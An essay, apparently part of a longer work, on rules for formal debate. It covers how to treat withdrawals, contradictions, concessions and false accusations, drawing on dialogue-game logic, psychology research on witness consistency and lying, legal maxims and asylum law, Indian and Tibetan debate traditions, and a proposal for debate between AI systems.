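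Krabbe's solution depends partly on the type of commitment. He calls a statement an assertion if the speaker must defend it when challenged. A speaker who makes a concession lets the other side use the statement in an argument but doesn't have to defend it. A speaker may withdraw an assertion without explaining why, since he is giving up part of his own position. Some concessions are presumptions, such as the usual reliability of a reference book, and a speaker who withdraws one must give a reason. Others are axioms that both sides have agreed to for the whole dialogue, and withdrawing one means leaving the dialogue.

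Krabbe also penalizes withdrawals. A speaker who withdraws a reason also loses any reasons that worked only together with it and any he gave to support it. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the good skating weather will hold because John told him it was in the almanac. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and turns to the weather reports. He keeps his main claim but can no longer use John's testimony to support it, and Olga would be wasting time if she went on asking whether John is honest. After a comment by Chris Reed, Krabbe restricted the rule to reasons that depend on one another, so that an independent argument for the same claim survives.

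Under a second rule, someone who accepts all the premises of the other side's argument must also accept its conclusion. To avoid the conclusion, he has to withdraw a premise, and if he has accepted an argument for that premise too, he has to withdraw one of that argument's premises as well. As he works backwards, he may reach something he has used in his own case, or something the rules don't allow him to withdraw. Evading a conclusion can therefore weaken his position, provided that the opponent has got him to accept enough supporting arguments beforehand.

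### Permissive and rigorous dialogue

These rules come from Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which combines two kinds of dialogue. The permissive kind follows Hamblin and lets speakers change their minds, but with consequences. The rigorous kind follows the logician Paul Lorenzen, whose games test whether one statement follows from others. Rigorous dialogue keeps to a single issue and allows no withdrawals except one that ends the dialogue.

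A speaker can call for a rigorous dialogue inside a permissive one. Suppose Ana has accepted several statements but refuses to accept a conclusion that Ben thinks they imply. Ben may demand a rigorous dialogue on that point alone. If he loses, the permissive dialogue continues where it left off. If he wins, Ana must accept the conclusion. She may withdraw it later, but only if she also withdraws at least one of the earlier statements Ben used to win.

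Walton and Krabbe also allow for commitments that a speaker does not know he has, which they call dark-side commitments. An opponent can infer them from the speaker's background or behaviour, including things he has said elsewhere. Krabbe uses Walton's example of George, a committed socialist tired of postal strikes, who proposes handing the Post Office to private enterprise. His friend Bob asks how a socialist can say that. As they talk, George may discover that his proposal conflicts with principles he holds more deeply, and he will then have to give up the proposal or modify his socialism. Bringing such conflicts to light is one purpose of the discussion, so George has not argued badly.

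Once a hidden commitment is revealed, it stays fixed for the rest of the dialogue. This rule could help two people understand their disagreement, but it is risky in a contest. In Krabbe's example, Olga, being "an honest discussant", admits that she has always trusted the almanac. A dishonest speaker could deny it. An honest speaker who accepts a mistaken account of his own principles could not correct it later. Prakken leaves these "dark-side" commitments out of his worked example because they are hard to model on a computer, and notes that they stop the rules from being fully public. A judge could at most enforce the rule for things a speaker had demonstrably said or done before the debate.

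Another weakness of the permissive game as a contest is that a stubborn player can avoid losing, however bad his arguments are. The game ends after a fixed number of turns, and a player wins only if his opponent gives up his own claim or accepts the player's.

### One dialogue under three rules

To compare the rules, suppose the ferry debate goes differently, with the same facts and sides. Ana argues that the last passenger boarded at 9:05, citing the harbour log, which she calls reliable, and that ferries leave as soon as everyone is aboard. Ben replies that the warning went out at 9:10 and the ferry was still at the quay at 9:15, so it sailed after the warning. Ana produces the coastguard's log, which records the warning at 9:20. Ben says he misread his notes and accepts the correction. He then points out that the harbour log records the ferry leaving at 9:40. Ana answers that perhaps the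 harbour log is not reliable, but gives no reason.

Ben's error is again honest, but Ana's last answer is an evasion, because she gives up the log only when it counts against her.

If withdrawal carries no penalty, Ben can correct himself freely, but Ana can also use it to evade. She can reject the log and still use the boarding time she took from it. If Ben finds another document, she can accept it and then drop it too.

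If the rules forbid withdrawal, Ben remains committed to 9:10. Accepting the coastguard's log makes him contradict himself, and if the first contradiction loses, the debate ends before he can mention the harbour log. He could avoid this by insisting on 9:10, which he now knows to be false, so the rule gives him a reason to defend his error with a lie. Ana wins because Ben contradicts himself first. If the debate had continued, she would have been committed to a warning at 9:20 and a departure at 9:40, and could not have consistently maintained that the ferry sailed before the warning.

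Under withdrawal with repair, Ben gives up 9:10 and the argument that depended on it. The ferry's presence at the quay at 9:15 no longer helps him, since the warning came later. He needs a new argument, which he can base on the harbour log. When Ana withdraws her trust in the log, she loses her argument about boarding and has nothing left to support her claim. Ben can no longer rely on her agreement about the log, so he has to defend the log, perhaps by showing that the harbourmaster records each departure as it happens.

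| Rule | Ben's error | Ana's evasion | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal | He corrects it at no cost | She keeps her argument | Ana |
| No withdrawal | It can lose him the debate | It would fail, if the debate got that far | Ana, because Ben erred first |
| Withdrawal with repair | He has to replace one argument | She loses her only argument | Ben, if he can support the log |

The third rule works best here, but partly because Ana had used the log herself. If she had only agreed that it was reliable and had based her case on something else, she could have withdrawn that agreement without weakening her case. Treating official records as presumptions would solve this problem, because she would then have to give a reason for doubting the log. A clever evader could also offer many separate arguments, so that withdrawing one statement never damages more than one of them.

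Repair does not distinguish honest speakers from dishonest ones either. The more a speaker has built on the statement he withdraws, the more he has to rebuild. If Ben's entire case had rested on 9:10, he would have had to start again, just as a liar would. He could not have done so under a rule that makes a single slip permanent.

### Late replies and enforced consistency

A speaker who corrects himself needs time to find a new argument, and an opponent may need to go back to something said much earlier. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) describes games that permit both. Each move after the first either attacks or surrenders to an earlier move by the other side. A move stands if the other side has surrendered to it, or if no attack on it stands. The person who made the opening claim is ahead while that claim stands. If his opponent asks him why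 and he has no answer, he is behind, so he cannot avoid defeat by refusing to give in.

Some games require players to answer each move immediately and allow only one answer. Prakken shows how this can be unfair. Suppose Ana makes an argument, Ben attacks it, and Ana defends it with a second argument. The premises of her two arguments together may give Ben a better objection to the first, which he could not have raised earlier because Ana had not yet stated all the premises. If he may answer her first argument only once, he cannot raise this objection, and the rule protects Ana from a problem that appears only when her statements are combined.

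If players could reply to earlier moves without limit, the losing side could stray from the point. In his stricter game, Prakken lets a player attack an earlier move only if the attack would change who is ahead, and the turn passes as soon as the lead changes. A player can still stall by asking for a reason for every reason given. Prakken's remedy is a third party who can reverse the burden of proof, so that the challenger has to argue against the statement he is questioning.

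Prakken proved that in these games the opening claim stands exactly when the defended premises support it, provided that the dialogue is finite, nobody has surrendered to anything, and the players have made every relevant argument that their premises allow. The claim may still be false, since a false premise counts in full if nobody challenges it. Real debaters are also unlikely to find every relevant argument.

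The result still holds if every move must also leave the speaker's commitments consistent, but another guarantee of fairness fails, because a speaker with a winning argument can lose over a statement he has stopped using. Suppose Ben supports the 9:40 departure with the captain's diary, and turns to the harbour log when Ana asks why anyone should trust the diary. Ana then argues that the diary is wrong, and that this casts doubt on something else Ben has said. His best reply is to agree that the diary is wrong and use the log to explain why this doesn't matter. But his earlier reliance on the diary is still among his commitments, so the rule forbids the reply as inconsistent. He can't withdraw the diary first, because the stricter game requires each move to affect who is ahead, and this withdrawal would not.

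Prakken also describes a way to do without the consistency rule. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the opponent can use two conflicting commitments as premises to defeat whatever the speaker argues. The speaker may not challenge his own commitments, so he has to withdraw one before he can answer. In the ferry debate, Ben would have to withdraw 9:10 before he could continue, but he would not lose for having said it.

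## What a contradiction shows about a speaker

How much Ben should lose for having said 9:10 depends on what the judge can learn from his contradiction. His two times for the warning cannot both be right, but the judge can't tell from logic alone which one to reject, whether to doubt the rest of what Ben says, or whether he lied.

People draw these further conclusions anyway, and psychologists have tested whether they hold for witnesses and suspects. The results give a judge good reason to doubt the contradictory statements, but much less reason to doubt the speaker's other statements or to call him a liar.

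### Contradictory answers and accurate witnesses

Brewer and colleagues, in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), asked potential jurors which behaviours on the stand show that a witness is inaccurate. The jurors rated statements that conflict with earlier ones as the strongest sign. The researchers then showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. They measured consistency in several ways, including the number of direct contradictions, and no single measure explained more than 10% of the variation in the witnesses' overall accuracy.

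The individual answers give a different picture. Fisher, Vrij and Leins, in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (2013), describe a series of experiments in which witnesses, usually students, saw a filmed crime or a staged event. Interviewers questioned them within half an hour and again up to two weeks later. In one of these experiments, by Gilbert and Fisher, the accuracy of an answer depended on what happened to it between the interviews:

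| Type of answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The same in both interviews | 95% |
| Given in the first interview and missing from the second | 93% |
| Given only in the second interview | 87% |
| Contradictory | 49% |

At most one of two contradictory answers can be right, so the highest possible score was 50%, and a score of 49% means that nearly every pair contained a correct answer. A judge who disregards both answers therefore usually loses a true statement, and she would do better to find out which one is true. Most of the new details in this experiment were also correct, although lawyers often attack witnesses for remembering something new in court.

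Across several experiments, the correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how inaccurate they were overall was mostly between 0 and 0.35, and even 0.35 explains only about 12% of the variation. Fisher, Vrij and Leins think this is because people remember the parts of a complex event almost independently. Brewer and colleagues divided a robbery into five parts, such as the offender's appearance, the bystanders' actions and the objects at the scene. They found that accuracy about one part did not predict accuracy about another, so a witness who is wrong about the robber's beard may be right about the gun.

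These witnesses were all trying to be accurate. A liar may make all his false statements for the same purpose, so they need not be independent of one another. The results therefore show only that a judge should not infer a generally poor memory from a few contradictions.

### How often honest speakers are inconsistent

Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, studied refugees whom Britain had admitted under group programmes. None had needed to describe persecution to obtain asylum, so they had nothing to gain from inventing a story. One of the researchers interviewed 27 Kosovans and 12 Bosnians twice through an interpreter, between 3 and 32 weeks apart. Each refugee described one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, answered the same 15 questions about each event in both interviews, and said which details were central to the experience and which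 were peripheral.

All 39 accounts changed between interviews. The number of discrepant details divided by the number of details in the first interview averaged 0.32, with individual rates from 0.01 to 0.65. One man first said that military police had "slapped around" his group and later that they had "badly beaten" them. Peripheral details changed more than central ones, although this difference was uncertain among the Kosovans alone. Discrepancies increased with the time between interviews among refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress (a correlation of 0.70), but not among the others. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this result and warned that it might be due to chance.

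The rate of 0.32 includes details that a refugee mentioned only the second time, so it is not a rate of contradiction. Southwick, Morgan, Nicolaou and Charney (1997) avoided this problem by giving 59 American veterans of the Gulf War a fixed checklist of 19 wartime experiences, one month after their return and again two years after it. According to a summary by the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), 52 of them (88%) changed at least one answer. They most often changed their answer about whether they had faced an extreme threat to their personal safety. As many changed from yes to no as from no to yes, so the veterans were not simply exaggerating more as time passed.

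People who answer a long list of questions are likely to change at least one answer, even if each answer is fairly stable. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of changing, 86% of people would change at least one of 19. A rule that debaters lose at their first contradiction therefore becomes harsher for honest debaters as the debate gets longer, unless they are allowed to correct themselves.

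Both studies show that honest people are often inconsistent about real and important events. A judge also needs to know whether liars are inconsistent more often, and neither study included liars.

### Why liars can be just as consistent

The medieval treatise that compared a good respondent to a liar with a good memory anticipated the main psychological explanation of why liars can be consistent. In 1999 the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars facing repeated questioning memorise what they said and repeat it, because they know a changed story looks suspicious. They proposed that truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, which introduces changes. If this is right, consistency could be a sign of lying.

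In *Partners in crime*, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) compared ten pairs of people who had eaten lunch together with ten pairs who had only agreed to say so. An interviewer questioned each person twice, separately from their partner. Liars were as consistent across their two interviews as truth-tellers, and lying partners agreed with each other more than truthful partners did. Truth-tellers added more new information in their second interviews. In an earlier experiment by Granhag and Strömwall, witnesses described a staged violent incident three times in 11 days. Liars and truth-tellers again did not differ in how much they repeated or left out, but in that experiment the liars added more.

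Direct contradictions were too rare in these experiments to reveal much. The lunch study produced three, and the analysed statements about the violent incident contained none, so the results are mainly about how far two accounts overlap. They do show that rehearsed liars may seldom contradict themselves, which limits how much a judge can rely on contradictions to detect them.

Observers nevertheless relied on consistency. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), in *Deception among pairs*, asked 120 students to pick out the liars in the lunch study. As their reason, the students most often cited whether the two members of a pair agreed, which in this case favoured the liars. Their accuracy was modest, and those with more statements to compare did no better.

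Other experiments have found liars less consistent, and the difference seems to depend on the questions. A liar who expects "What did you do at the restaurant?" can prepare an answer. When Vrij and colleagues asked pairs which of them had finished eating first, the lying pairs contradicted each other more than the truthful ones. In a study by Leins, Fisher and Vrij, people described a room in one interview and drew it in the other. Truth-tellers stayed consistent, but liars were much less consistent than when both interviews used the same method. A debate in which each side knows the questions beforehand is closer to the lunch study.

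### Conflicts with independent evidence

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and separates four kinds of consistency. The effect size, *g*, is how many standard deviations more consistent truth-tellers are than liars, on average. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, *g* also determines the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar. That chance would be 50% if consistency did not help tell the two groups apart.

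| What has to agree | *g* | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 | 61% |
| A statement and other evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The result for two statements by the same person is evidence that liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent. The data were nearly ten times as probable if that is true as if the two differ. The small difference within a single statement came mainly from rare outright contradictions and, according to the analysis, is fragile. The result for groups was inconclusive.

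Only conflict with other evidence separates liars from truth-tellers well. In a 2005 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues told some participants to steal a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, and others to look for a film there, which meant moving the briefcase. A week later, an interviewer accused all of them of theft. He had evidence, such as fingerprints on the briefcase, that fitted both the theft and the innocent errand. When he disclosed this evidence at the start, guilty and innocent participants gave accounts that were equally consistent with it, because the guilty could adapt their stories. When he asked his questions first, the guilty contradicted the evidence much more, because they tried to distance themselves from the briefcase without knowing what evidence he had, while the innocent had no reason to deny touching it.

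*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more than innocent ones, and that they do so more when the interviewer discloses it late or gradually. It also finds signs that small studies have inflated some effects. Most participants in this research have been students who committed trivial thefts because an experimenter told them to. The experimenters also knew their evidence was genuine, whereas in a debate a document used as evidence may be wrong, or an honest speaker may have misremembered what it records.

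The judge in the ferry debate should therefore pay more attention to the clash between Ana's 9:00 and the harbour log's 9:40 than to Ben's two times. The judge would learn less from this clash if Ana had read the log before she spoke, because she could then have chosen a lie that fitted it. A rule that makes both sides exchange all their documents in advance helps them prepare, but it also helps a liar avoid contradicting those documents.

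### The likelihood ratio of a contradiction

The strength of a contradiction as evidence of lying is a likelihood ratio, which is how often liars contradict themselves divided by how often honest speakers do:

- likelihood ratio = Pr(contradiction | told at least one lie) ÷ Pr(contradiction | said only what he believed)

The likelihood ratio for a contradiction is its probability if the speaker lied divided by its probability if the speaker was honest. A ratio of 1 means that the contradiction gives the judge no information about whether the speaker lied, and a ratio below 1 means that it is a sign of honesty. The judge multiplies the earlier odds that the speaker lied by this ratio to get the odds after the contradiction.

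Suppose that 100 of 1,000 debaters lie, and that 30% of liars and 20% of honest debaters contradict themselves. Liars are then 1.5 times as likely as honest debaters to contradict themselves. Thirty liars and 180 honest debaters do so, so a contradiction raises the probability that a debater is lying only from 10% to 14%. A judge who ruled against all 210 would punish 20% of honest debaters and miss 70% of liars. Now suppose that 60% of liars and 6% of honest debaters contradict a reliable document, which makes liars 10 times as likely to do so. Of the 114 debaters who contradict the document, 60 are liars, or 53%, so nearly half of those the judge would punish are still honest.

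The percentages are invented, but experiments have produced ratios of both sizes. Inconsistency was between four and about eight times as common among liars as among truth-tellers in studies by Walczyk and colleagues, who used an automated interview, and Vrij and colleagues, who had people describe a route forwards and then backwards. Ordinary interviews gave much lower figures. For consistency as a sign of honesty, the ratio has ranged from 0.5 to 2. The lowest figure comes from an unpublished Dutch study in which six pairs of people visited a zoo and six other pairs invented a visit, and the invented stories matched better. By comparison, a properly conducted eyewitness identification has a ratio of about 15.

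The ratio also depends on what the contradiction is about. Honest people often get the time of a phone call wrong, but they rarely get their own country of birth wrong. For a fact like country of birth, the denominator is very small, so a contradiction can be strong evidence of a lie.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts have long had a maxim for such cases, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". In *The Santissima Trinidad* (1822), Justice Joseph Story of the US Supreme Court wrote that courts should apply it when a witness testifies falsely about something he could hardly be mistaken about, such as the country of his birth. Story thus restricted the maxim to falsehoods that are much more likely to come from a liar than from an honest witness.

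Modern versions are also limited. Under New York's standard instruction, criminal jurors who find that a witness intentionally testified falsely about a material fact may disregard all of his testimony or only the part they find untruthful. Like the law of perjury, this requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest error such as Ben's 9:10 would not be enough. Jurors can also choose how much of the testimony to reject, whereas a judge applying a strict lie penalty has no choice.

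The case for the maxim is that a witness who has deliberately deceived the court once has shown that he is willing to do so, and his other statements may also be meant to deceive. The finding that people remember different parts of an event independently doesn't rebut this argument, because it comes from witnesses who were trying to tell the truth. Also, if the judge rejected only the statements she knew to be lies, a witness could lie with little risk to the rest of his testimony.

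John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, called the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" worthless. Jurors may disbelieve a witness without it, and people who lie about one thing do not lie about everything. A man may lie about why he was on a street at midnight to hide a visit to a lover, yet accurately describe the robbery he saw there. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), an asylum case, Judge Richard Posner called the doctrine discredited. He complained that the immigration judge had not distinguished material lies from innocent mistakes and trivial inconsistencies, and observed that few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited all of a witness's testimony.

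Wigmore's objection is strong against a rule that makes the judge disbelieve everything a proven liar says, but weaker against one that lets her trust the liar less. Posner's objection is about how a judge infers a lie from an inconsistency. The experiments support him, since an inconsistency between two statements by the same person hardly distinguishes liars from honest speakers.

### The US asylum rule of 2005

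Before 2005, several US appeals courts held that an immigration judge could disbelieve an asylum seeker because of an inconsistency only if it went to the heart of the claim, such as whether soldiers had arrested him. Congress removed this requirement in the REAL ID Act of 2005. A judge may now take into account any inconsistency, inaccuracy or falsehood, whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". She may compare an applicant's written and oral statements, whenever he made them and whether or not he was under oath. She must consider all the circumstances, and the law does not require her to reject an applicant because of an inconsistency.

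One reason to count small details is that asylum seekers often have few documents, so the judge may have little except their accounts to go on. Herlihy and colleagues set out another reason, from the psychology of memory, before challenging it. Someone who was never arrested can construct the outline of an arrest from general knowledge, but not the specific details of a particular day. On this view, peripheral details test real memory better than central ones. Someone inventing a story may also take most care over the central events, because he expects questions about them.

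But Herlihy and colleagues found that honest refugees were less consistent about peripheral details than about central ones. The 2005 rule therefore lets judges count the kind of inconsistency that honest applicants produce most often. This would be reasonable if liars produced it much more often, but the refugee study included no liars and so cannot show whether they do. The pooled experiments found no difference between liars and truth-tellers in how consistent a person's two statements were. Those results may not apply to asylum hearings, though, because few of the participants had lived through anything comparable to what refugees have. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* recommends that future studies separate central from peripheral inconsistencies.

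Medical evidence from the United States points to the same risk. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* examines clinicians' affidavits, including one about a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo. In her interview, she placed events within a few months that her own affidavit had spread over several years. A judge comparing the two accounts would find a large discrepancy, which the clinicians connected with her difficulty remembering.

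The duty to consider all the circumstances gives applicants some protection. In *Shrestha v. Holder* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states said that judges should not reject applicants over trivial inconsistencies that have no bearing on their truthfulness. This helps only if judges can tell which inconsistencies have no bearing on truthfulness. Herlihy and Turner report in *Untested assumptions* (2015) that looking for contradictions was the most common rule of thumb in a study of Swedish Migration Board members. If the link between delay and inconsistency is real, two honest refugees with the same severe symptoms could receive different decisions because one waited longer for a hearing.

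## Scoring concessions, silence and false accusations

A contradiction is weak evidence that a speaker is lying, but the judge can also watch how each side responds to the other. When Ana makes an argument, Ben can admit that she is right, say nothing, or allege a fault in it. The rules set the penalty for each response, and the wrong penalty gives him a reason to respond dishonestly. If every admission loses the debate, he does better by contesting points he knows are true. If false accusations go unpunished, he can gain by making many of them. If they are punished too heavily, he does better by keeping quiet about real faults that he might fail to prove.

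Indian logicians wrote rules for concessions, silence and false accusations well over a thousand years ago. Researchers who design debates between AI systems have since run into the same difficulties.

### The 22 grounds of defeat

The *Nyāya-sūtra* is the founding text of Nyāya, the Hindu school of philosophy that specialised in logic and debate. Its date is disputed, and Jha, in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, prints a survey of estimates that run from the sixth century BC to after AD 500. The text distinguishes three kinds of debate:

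- **Discussion** (*vāda*): two people support and attack positions with proofs, in order to find the truth.
- **Wrangling** (*jalpa*): each side still defends a position, but wants to win, and may use quibbles and misleading objections.
- **Cavil** (*vitaṇḍā*): one side attacks without defending any position of its own.

Nyāya authors defended wrangling and cavil as protection. One aphorism compares the two to thorny branches that cover sprouting seeds. *Dharmakīrti's Vādanyāya and the History of Conceptions of Debate in Indian Logic* (Sasaki 2020) cites the explanation of an early commentator, Vātsyāyana, that people enter hostile debate wanting to win, but their purpose should be to defend knowledge, not to gain profit, honour or reputation.

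The *Carakasaṃhitā*, a medical treatise with one of the earliest detailed Indian accounts of debate, advises doctors on how to handle a weak opponent in front of a friendly but ignorant audience. The doctor should talk in long, tangled sentences, mock the opponent, give him no chance to speak, and announce that the opponent's thesis "has been abandoned". The treatise does not require that the opponent has actually abandoned it.

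A ground of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) is a mistake for which a debater deserves to lose. The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists 22, and Vidyabhusana (1913), in *The Nyaya Sutras of Gotama*, translates and explains each one. They fall roughly into six groups:

| Kind of mistake | Grounds of defeat |
|---|---|
| Changing or undermining one's case | Hurting, shifting, opposing or renouncing the proposition; shifting the reason; deviating from a tenet |
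| Failing to make a relevant, clear argument | Shifting the topic; the meaningless; the unintelligible; the incoherent; the inopportune (giving the parts of an argument in the wrong order) |
| Saying the wrong amount | Saying too little; saying too much; repetition |
| Failing to answer | Silence; ignorance; non-ingenuity; evasion |
| Mishandling a fault | Admission of an opinion; overlooking the censurable; censuring the non-censurable |
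| Reasoning badly | The semblance of a reason (a fallacy) |

Lying is not one of the 22 mistakes, so a liar who argues in good order may commit none of them. A debater can lose even with a true thesis if he gives two reasons when one would be enough.

### Abandoning or contradicting one's thesis

Vidyabhusana illustrates several of the grounds with one dispute. A debater argues that sound is not eternal, because we perceive it through the senses, as we do a pot. His opponent objects that we also perceive the type "pot", which all individual pots share, and that types are eternal. The debater can now lose in four ways:

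- He hurts his proposition if he accepts that the pot, his own example, is eternal like the type. He then has to conclude that sound is eternal too.
- He shifts his proposition if he now claims only that sound is "non-eternal and not all-pervasive", to separate it from types, which are all-pervasive.
- He renounces his proposition if he asks, "Who says that sound is non-eternal?"
- He shifts his reason if he now says that sound is perceptible and also belongs to a type, which the type "pot" does not.

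A debater opposes his own proposition when the reason he gives for it conflicts with it from the start. Vidyabhusana's example is someone who argues that a substance is distinct from its qualities because we perceive it as not distinct from its colour. The remaining ground in this group is deviating from a tenet of a school the debater has promised to follow. He does this if the school holds that nothing comes into existence from non-existence and he admits under pressure that some things do.

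The rule against renouncing a proposition is easy to defend. A debater who denies having said something that everyone heard is trying to avoid being held to it, and any list of commitments would show that he said it. The rule against shifting the reason is harsher, because the debater in the example has improved his argument. His new reason excludes the counterexample, which anyone looking for the truth should welcome. Under Krabbe's rules, he could have withdrawn the old reason and continued with the new one.

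In a contest, though, a speaker who could revise his claim freely could add an exception for each counterexample until time ran out. If he loses for revising, he has a reason to think of the obvious counterexamples before he speaks, but he may also lose because of a gap he could not have foreseen.

### Silence, missed faults and false accusations

A debater may fall silent because he is beaten or because he has not understood his opponent. The *Nyāya-sūtra* uses the audience to tell these apart. If a debater has stated his proposition three times and the audience has understood it, an opponent who still says nothing loses. The opponent also loses if he alone fails to understand the proposition, or if he understands it but cannot think of a reply. But if neither the opponent nor the audience understands an argument after three repetitions, the debater who made it loses, since he may be using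 obscure or hurried words to hide a weak case.

A debater who breaks off by claiming urgent business also loses, for evasion. Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 03*, notes that this has nothing to do with logic, and says nearly the same of the failure to find a reply. Both rules make the debate finish, but a debater with the right answer will lose to a mistaken opponent who thinks faster.

Some concessions are implicit. If one man says "You are a thief" and the other replies "You too are a thief", the second man has not denied the charge. The *Nyāya-sūtra* counts such a reply as "admission of an opinion", a ground of defeat. Vidyabhusana describes a debate in which both sides do this:

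1. The first debater says that sound is not eternal, because it is an effect of effort.
2. The second says that sound is eternal, because it is an effect of effort. He means that effort reveals a sound that already existed.
3. The first objects that this reason is inconclusive, because an "effect of effort" may be something that effort produces or something that it reveals.
4. The second replies that the first debater's own reason has the same defect.
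5. The first says that the second has thereby admitted the defect in his own argument.
6. The second says that the first has now done so too.

Vidyabhusana comments that by this point neither man is fit to argue with. The first debater could have ended the dispute at the third step by explaining that he meant something that did not exist until effort produced it. Treating a counter-accusation as a confession is reasonable when the accused man had a defence and did not use it. But the counter-accusation may be true and important. If Ana and Ben both rely on an unreliable witness, the judge needs to know that about both of them.

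The two remaining grounds in this group apply to a debater who "overlooks the censurable", failing to point out a fault, and to one who "censures the non-censurable", alleging a fault that is not there. Vidyabhusana explains that the audience should announce a missed fault, because the person who committed it will not confess. Otherwise, to win because Ben missed her mistake, Ana would have to point it out herself.

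Together these rules determine how sure a debater should be before he makes an accusation. Suppose Ben thinks there is a probability *p* that Ana's argument contains a certain fault, and that the audience will find out whether it does. The penalty is 1 for missing a real fault and *c* for alleging a false one. He should speak if the expected penalty for speaking, *c*(1 − *p*), is less than the expected penalty for silence, *p*; that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If both mistakes lose the debate, as they do in the *Nyāya-sūtra*, he should speak whenever the fault is more likely than not. If the penalty for a false accusation is twice the penalty for a missed fault, he should be at least 67% sure, and if it is nine times as large, 90% sure.

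A rule that deters false accusations will therefore also deter some true ones. How many it deters depends on how often honest debaters are unsure, and the calculation fails if the audience cannot recognise a false accusation.

### Dharmakīrti's two grounds

The Buddhist logician Dharmakīrti, who lived from about 600 to 660 according to Sasaki, in *Dharmakīrti's interpretation of nigrahasthāna (2)*, cut the list from 22 to two. His *Vādanyāya* assigns one ground of defeat to each side:

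- The proponent, who offers a proof, is at fault if he leaves out something the proof needs or says something that is no part of it.
- The opponent, who criticises the proof, is at fault for *adoṣodbhāvana*. The Sanskrit compound can mean either "not pointing out a fault" or "pointing out what is not a fault", and Dharmakīrti used both meanings.

According to *Indian Logic*, Dharmakīrti argued, partly for economy, that a logician who has already explained which theses, reasons and examples are defective doesn't need a separate theory of how people lose debates. Gan and Chen (2024) describe his work as a revision of the Nyāya list that accepts some of its faults. Jayanta, a later Nyāya philosopher, replied that the 22 grounds were only illustrations. The *Nyāya-sūtra* traces them all to misunderstanding or failure to understand, and Jayanta thought that Dharmakīrti's two grounds, properly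 interpreted, amounted to the same thing.

Jayanta has a good case on this point, since a debater who knows either short definition can work out most of the long list. The disagreement about the purpose of debate is more fundamental. Dharmakīrti rejected debating to win. He held that educated people debate to benefit others, and do not boast, humiliate their opponents or talk nonsense. He also rejected the defence that trickery protects the truth, writing that by the same reasoning one could protect it with fingernails, slaps, weapons or fire.

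He therefore redefined victory. A proponent wins by explaining the truth to others, and an opponent wins by showing a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding. Sasaki points out that neither wins or loses if the proponent gives a correct proof but fails to answer when the opponent alleges a fault that is not there. The proof was correct, but the proponent hasn't explained the truth because he left the opponent's mistake uncorrected.

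In the ferry debate, Ben might prove his case from the harbour log, and Ana might falsely object that the log belongs to another port. If Ben cannot answer, the debate is a draw under Dharmakīrti's rule. This is fair to the evidence, since the judge now has no good reason to trust the log, and it is better for Ben than losing. But it rewards Ana, who would have lost if she had kept quiet and now has a chance of a draw. If Ben exposes her objection as false, she loses, as she would have anyway. A dishonest debater who is losing should therefore always try a false accusation, unless it carries some further penalty.

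Dharmakīrti expected educated people to refrain from such tactics, but a rule-maker cannot count on that. The later Nyāya writer Bhāsarvajña agreed that a person free of passion should have no wish to win, but thought that such a person might have to fight when provoked by an aggressive debater. He wrote that without a hedge of thorns, wild animals such as Buddhists would eat the sprout of knowledge.

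### The Tibetan defender

Tibetan monks built their own practice of debate on Dharmakīrti's logic, and it treats concessions as ordinary moves. A seated defender answers a standing challenger, who puts forward short arguments such as "It follows that sound is impermanent, because it is a product." The defender has a small set of replies:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "I accept" | He agrees with the conclusion |
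| "The reason is not established" | He denies that sound is a product |
| "There is no pervasion" | He denies that all products are impermanent |
| "Why?" | He asks for a reason, if the challenger has stated only a conclusion |

Each objection names the part of the argument that the defender rejects, so the defender cannot make a vague accusation of error, and the challenger knows what he has to prove next. If the defender rejects neither the reason nor the pervasion, he has to accept the conclusion.

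The challenger tries to get the defender to accept the reason and the pervasion while also committing himself to denying the conclusion, which leaves him no consistent reply. The challenger then slaps the back of one hand into the palm of the other and cries "Tsha!" to announce the contradiction. This is embarrassing, but it need not end the debate. The defender can revise an answer and continue, and he suffers a more serious defeat if he has to give up the main thesis he set out to defend. The scoring thus distinguishes a contradiction along the way from the loss of the thesis, which the strict rules of the *Nyāya-sūtra* do not. It still doesn't measure whether the defender believed his answers.

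### Losing by changing one's answer

Irving and colleagues were stricter in their proposal for debate between AI systems. In their holiday example, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. Alice could defend Alaska by pointing out that Bali requires a passport. If she instead says "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should lose, even though Hawaii is warm and an American traveller needs no passport to go there. By dropping Alaska, she has conceded that Bali was a good enough answer to it.

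Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. They defend it on the grounds that, by the end of training, both systems should already be using their best arguments. A system that knows about Hawaii should mention it in its opening answer, and the penalty for switching pushes it to do so next time.

The rule also keeps debates short, since the judge follows only one line of argument. If debaters could switch lines whenever they were losing, she could no longer assume that the abandoned line was the strongest, so she could infer little from it about the others.

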